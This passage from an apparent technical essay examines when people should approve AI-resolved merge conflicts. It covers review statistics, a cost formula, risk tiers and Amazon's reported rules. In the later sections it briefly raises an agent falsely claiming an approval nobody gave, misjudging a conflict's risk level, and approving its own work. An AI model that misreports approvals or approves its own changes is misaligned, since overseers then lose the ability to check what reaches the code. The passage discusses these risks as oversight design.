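| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| With human approval but no comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| With an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

Among the pull requests that people still reviewed, the share they approved without comment rose from a little over half to about 70 percent. A reviewer who leaves no comment may have read the code carefully, so this doesn't prove that reviewers missed more. But the typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while silently approving roughly twice as many as before. If a rule sent these reviewers more merges, many of the extra approvals might be silent too.

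There is less review elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no detected AI use, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with AI use. By June 2026, comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 percent of their early-2024 level for pull requests that used AI, and to 46 percent for the others. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), most reviewers said AI-written pull requests had increased the volume they had to deal with.

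Automated review may not free up enough time. *Level Up!* found that developers who used AI review were no less likely to struggle to keep up, although they reported that it helped with speed and quality.

In the study by He and colleagues, the share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly as human review declined, which seems to weaken the case for mandatory approval. If reviewers had been stopping many serious faults, less review should have led to more reverts. Automated reviewers may have caught the faults instead, or the human reviews that disappeared may not have been catching many.

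But a revert rate is a poor way to detect silent reversals, because nobody reverts a loss they haven't noticed, and someone who notices that the cap is gone may add it back in a new commit. He and colleagues also checked whether a developer who submitted an AI-written pull request was more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository within 7 or 14 days, and found no significant difference. This wouldn't reveal many reversals either, because the person who restores the cap is likely to be the colleague who wrote it, not the developer whose merge removed it. The researchers conclude that quality didn't suddenly drop but that they can't rule out other harms.

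Approval also causes delay. At the same company, AI-written pull requests took about 20 percent longer than others to go from first human review to merge, after adjusting for size, author and month. While a pull request waits, new changes to main may cause another conflict, and if the model's new resolution also needs approval, the wait starts again.

Whether an approval is worth its cost depends on four quantities. Let *p* be the chance that a resolution contains a loss that the automatic checks missed, *c* the chance that a reviewer catches it, *L* the hours that an uncaught loss would cost, and *t* the hours that the review takes. Approval is worthwhile if:

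```
p × c × L > t
```

Suppose a merge has a 5 percent chance (*p*) of losing a change, a reviewer has a 50 percent chance (*c*) of catching the loss, and a review takes 15 minutes. Requiring approval then saves time only if a lost change would create more than 10 hours of work (*L*). If a script lists the missing lines for the reviewer, so that *c* rises to 80 percent and the review takes six minutes, the threshold falls to 2.5 hours. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured *p* or *c*. But *L* varies far more between a spelling correction and a security fix than the other quantities probably do, which is a good reason to base approval on risk.

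### Approval according to risk

Under a risk-based rule, a model has more authority where a lost change would do little harm. Three conflicts show how this could work.

When two people reword the same sentence in a user guide, a model could resolve the conflict and merge the result after automatic checks, because a bad sentence is easy to correct. But a person should look at any documentation merge that loses more than a line or two, because larger losses can pass the usual checks, as the one in Antigravity's merge did.

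Some documents need the same care as code. Amazon attributes one of its 2026 incidents to an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A merge that restored an old instruction to an operations manual without anyone noticing could cause a similar mistake.

The `retry_delay` conflict carries more risk, because losing the cap would bring back 17-minute waits. A model could commit a resolution to the branch, but a person should approve it before it reaches main. Passing tests is not enough, because no resolution fully preserves both the cap and the jitter, and someone has to decide which one to compromise. The developer who added the cap is the best person to ask.

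An authorization check, which decides what a user is allowed to do, needs the strictest rule. Suppose the base lets users delete only their own documents:

```python
def can_delete(user, doc):
    return user.id == doc.owner_id
```

The main side fixes a security hole by adding `and not user.suspended`, so that suspended users can't delete anything. The branch side adds `or user.is_admin`, so that administrators can delete any document. A model might combine the two additions in either of these ways:

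```python
# A: suspension applies to everyone
return (user.id == doc.owner_id or user.is_admin) and not user.suspended

# B: administrators are exempt from suspension
return user.id == doc.owner_id and not user.suspended or user.is_admin
```

Python evaluates `and` before `or`, so in B the suspension applies only to owners who aren't administrators:

| User | Base | Main side | Branch side | A | B |
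|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active owner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Suspended owner, not an administrator | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Active administrator, not the owner | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Suspended administrator, not the owner | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Suspended administrator who is the owner | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |

B contains both additions word for word. It passes the tests the two developers would most likely have written, one checking that a suspended owner can't delete a document and the other that an active administrator can. But a suspended administrator can now delete every document in the system.

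The formal condition for a conflict-free merge absurdly requires that a suspended administrator can delete other people's documents but not their own. Only someone who knows the policy on suspended administrators can resolve this conflict, so the model should at most propose a resolution, and a person responsible for security should approve it before anyone commits it.

| | Documentation edit | `retry_delay` | Authorization check |
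|---|---|---|---|
| Model's authority | Merge | Commit to the branch | Propose |
| Automatic checks | Links and missing lines | Both sides' tests and missing lines, with reasons | The same, plus a test for every combination of roles |
| Approval | None for a small edit with no unexplained loss | One reviewer, preferably the author of the affected change | A person responsible for security, before the commit |

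The agent shouldn't set the risk level itself, because if it overlooks the suspension rule, it may also classify the conflict as harmless. Existing tools can set levels by file path instead. VS Code can require approval before an agent edits files that match a pattern, and GitHub lets administrators choose which paths Copilot may approve.

Paths are only an approximate guide, since a project may have an authorization check in a file called `utils.py`. A team can limit the resulting errors by treating unclassified files the same way as `retry_delay` and by applying the highest level of any file in the merge to the whole merge. It should also raise the level if the model edited code outside the conflict hunks, which `--remerge-diff` can show.

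Requiring approval for every resolution means nobody has to classify them. This may suit a small project with few conflicts, or a system such as medical software in which almost any lost change could be serious. In a busy project with ordinary code, every documentation merge that reviewers have to approve leaves them less attention for a merge that changes an authorization check.

### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

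In March 2026, several news outlets reported that Amazon had tightened its rules for AI-assisted changes after failures of its shopping website. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, relays a Financial Times report that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. Amazon told Rogelberg that it had no such requirement, and in its own statement it denied reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

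Amazon also disputes that AI caused the failures. It says that only the incident with the outdated wiki involved an AI tool, and that none involved AI-written code. But *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of an internal document. The first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and someone deleted that reference before the meeting Amazon had prepared the document for.

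Reports of another measure are more consistent. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes temporary restrictions on about 335 systems that directly affect customers, such as ordering and payments. It cites internal documents that several outlets had reported on. NDTV quotes Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, as saying the measures would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the retail business.

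Amazon's cloud division, AWS, introduced separate safeguards after an incident involving its coding tool Kiro. Amazon says they include mandatory peer review for access to production systems, which are the ones customers use. It attributes the incident to misconfigured access controls, which it says could happen with any developer tool.

Amazon therefore hasn't been confirmed to require senior approval for AI-assisted code. As reported, the 90-day measure resembles risk-based approval, because it depends on a system's importance rather than on whether AI wrote the change. These accounts don't show whether the restrictions prevented any failures, and none of the incidents is known to have involved a merge conflict.

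### Making an approval count

An approval protects the merged code only if the reviewer saw the resolution. Suppose a colleague approves the `jitter` pull request on Monday, the cap reaches main on Tuesday, and Copilot resolves the conflict on Wednesday by keeping the branch's line. Unless the project cancels approvals after new commits, Monday's approval still counts. With `/pr automerge` running, GitHub could then merge the pull request and remove the cap from main, even though the project requires a review.

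Cancelling approvals after every push would prevent this but create more work. Reviewers can reduce that work by using `--remerge-diff` to limit the second review to the model's conflict resolutions. Cancelling approvals doesn't protect code that changes after the last approval, as happened in GitHub's merge queue failure.

Whoever resolves a conflict shouldn't also approve the result. GitHub applies a version of this rule to pull requests that Copilot creates. It doesn't count the approval of the developer who requested one toward the required number of approvals. GitHub's wording doesn't cover a developer who asks Copilot to resolve a conflict in a colleague's pull request and then approves it. That developer directed the work too, so a team should require a different approver.

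A model could also approve its own work. GitHub (2026) announced in August that Copilot's code review can automatically review pull requests written by Copilot's cloud agent. In September, GitHub added an option to count Copilot's approval toward the required number of approvals (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The option is off by default, and new commits cancel Copilot's approval just as they cancel a person's. But the September announcement doesn't exclude pull requests that Copilot wrote or in which it resolved conflicts. A team that wants a person's judgment on those merges should leave the option off for the paths concerned or require a human approval as well.

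A reviewing model from a different company is only partly independent of the model that did the merge, because the Cursor user reported that models from Anthropic and Google made the same mistake.

Requiring approval from code owners can help the right person see a merge. On GitHub, a file in the repository can assign people or teams to particular paths, and a project can require their approval when a pull request changes those paths. A security team could own the authorization code, for example. But the owner of `network.py` may not be the person who added the cap. The rule also fails if a resolution keeps main's version of the whole file, because the pull request then no longer changes that file and doesn't need its owner's approval. The list of missing lines should therefore go to the people who wrote them as well as to the code owners.

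The last requirement is a record of who or what resolved each hunk. Git stores one author for a merge commit, even if a model resolved four hunks and a developer resolved the fifth. A team could add a note like this to the commit message for each hunk:

```
Conflict: network.py, retry_delay
Resolved-by: Copilot, at Ana's request
Reason: adds jitter after the cap; waits can reach 61 seconds
Approved-by: Ben, who added the cap
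```

The agent can write the reason, but a script should fill in the approver from the hosting platform's records, so the agent can't claim an approval that nobody gave. If the project squashes its pull requests, the script should also copy the note into the squashed commit's message.

When someone later discovers that a fix has disappeared, the note shows whether a person or a model made the decision and whether the fix's author agreed to it. After a few hundred conflicts, the team could use these notes to compare how often its models and its developers lose changes, and to measure how often reviewers catch the losses. It could then replace the guesses for *p* and *c* with these figures and adjust the risk levels.
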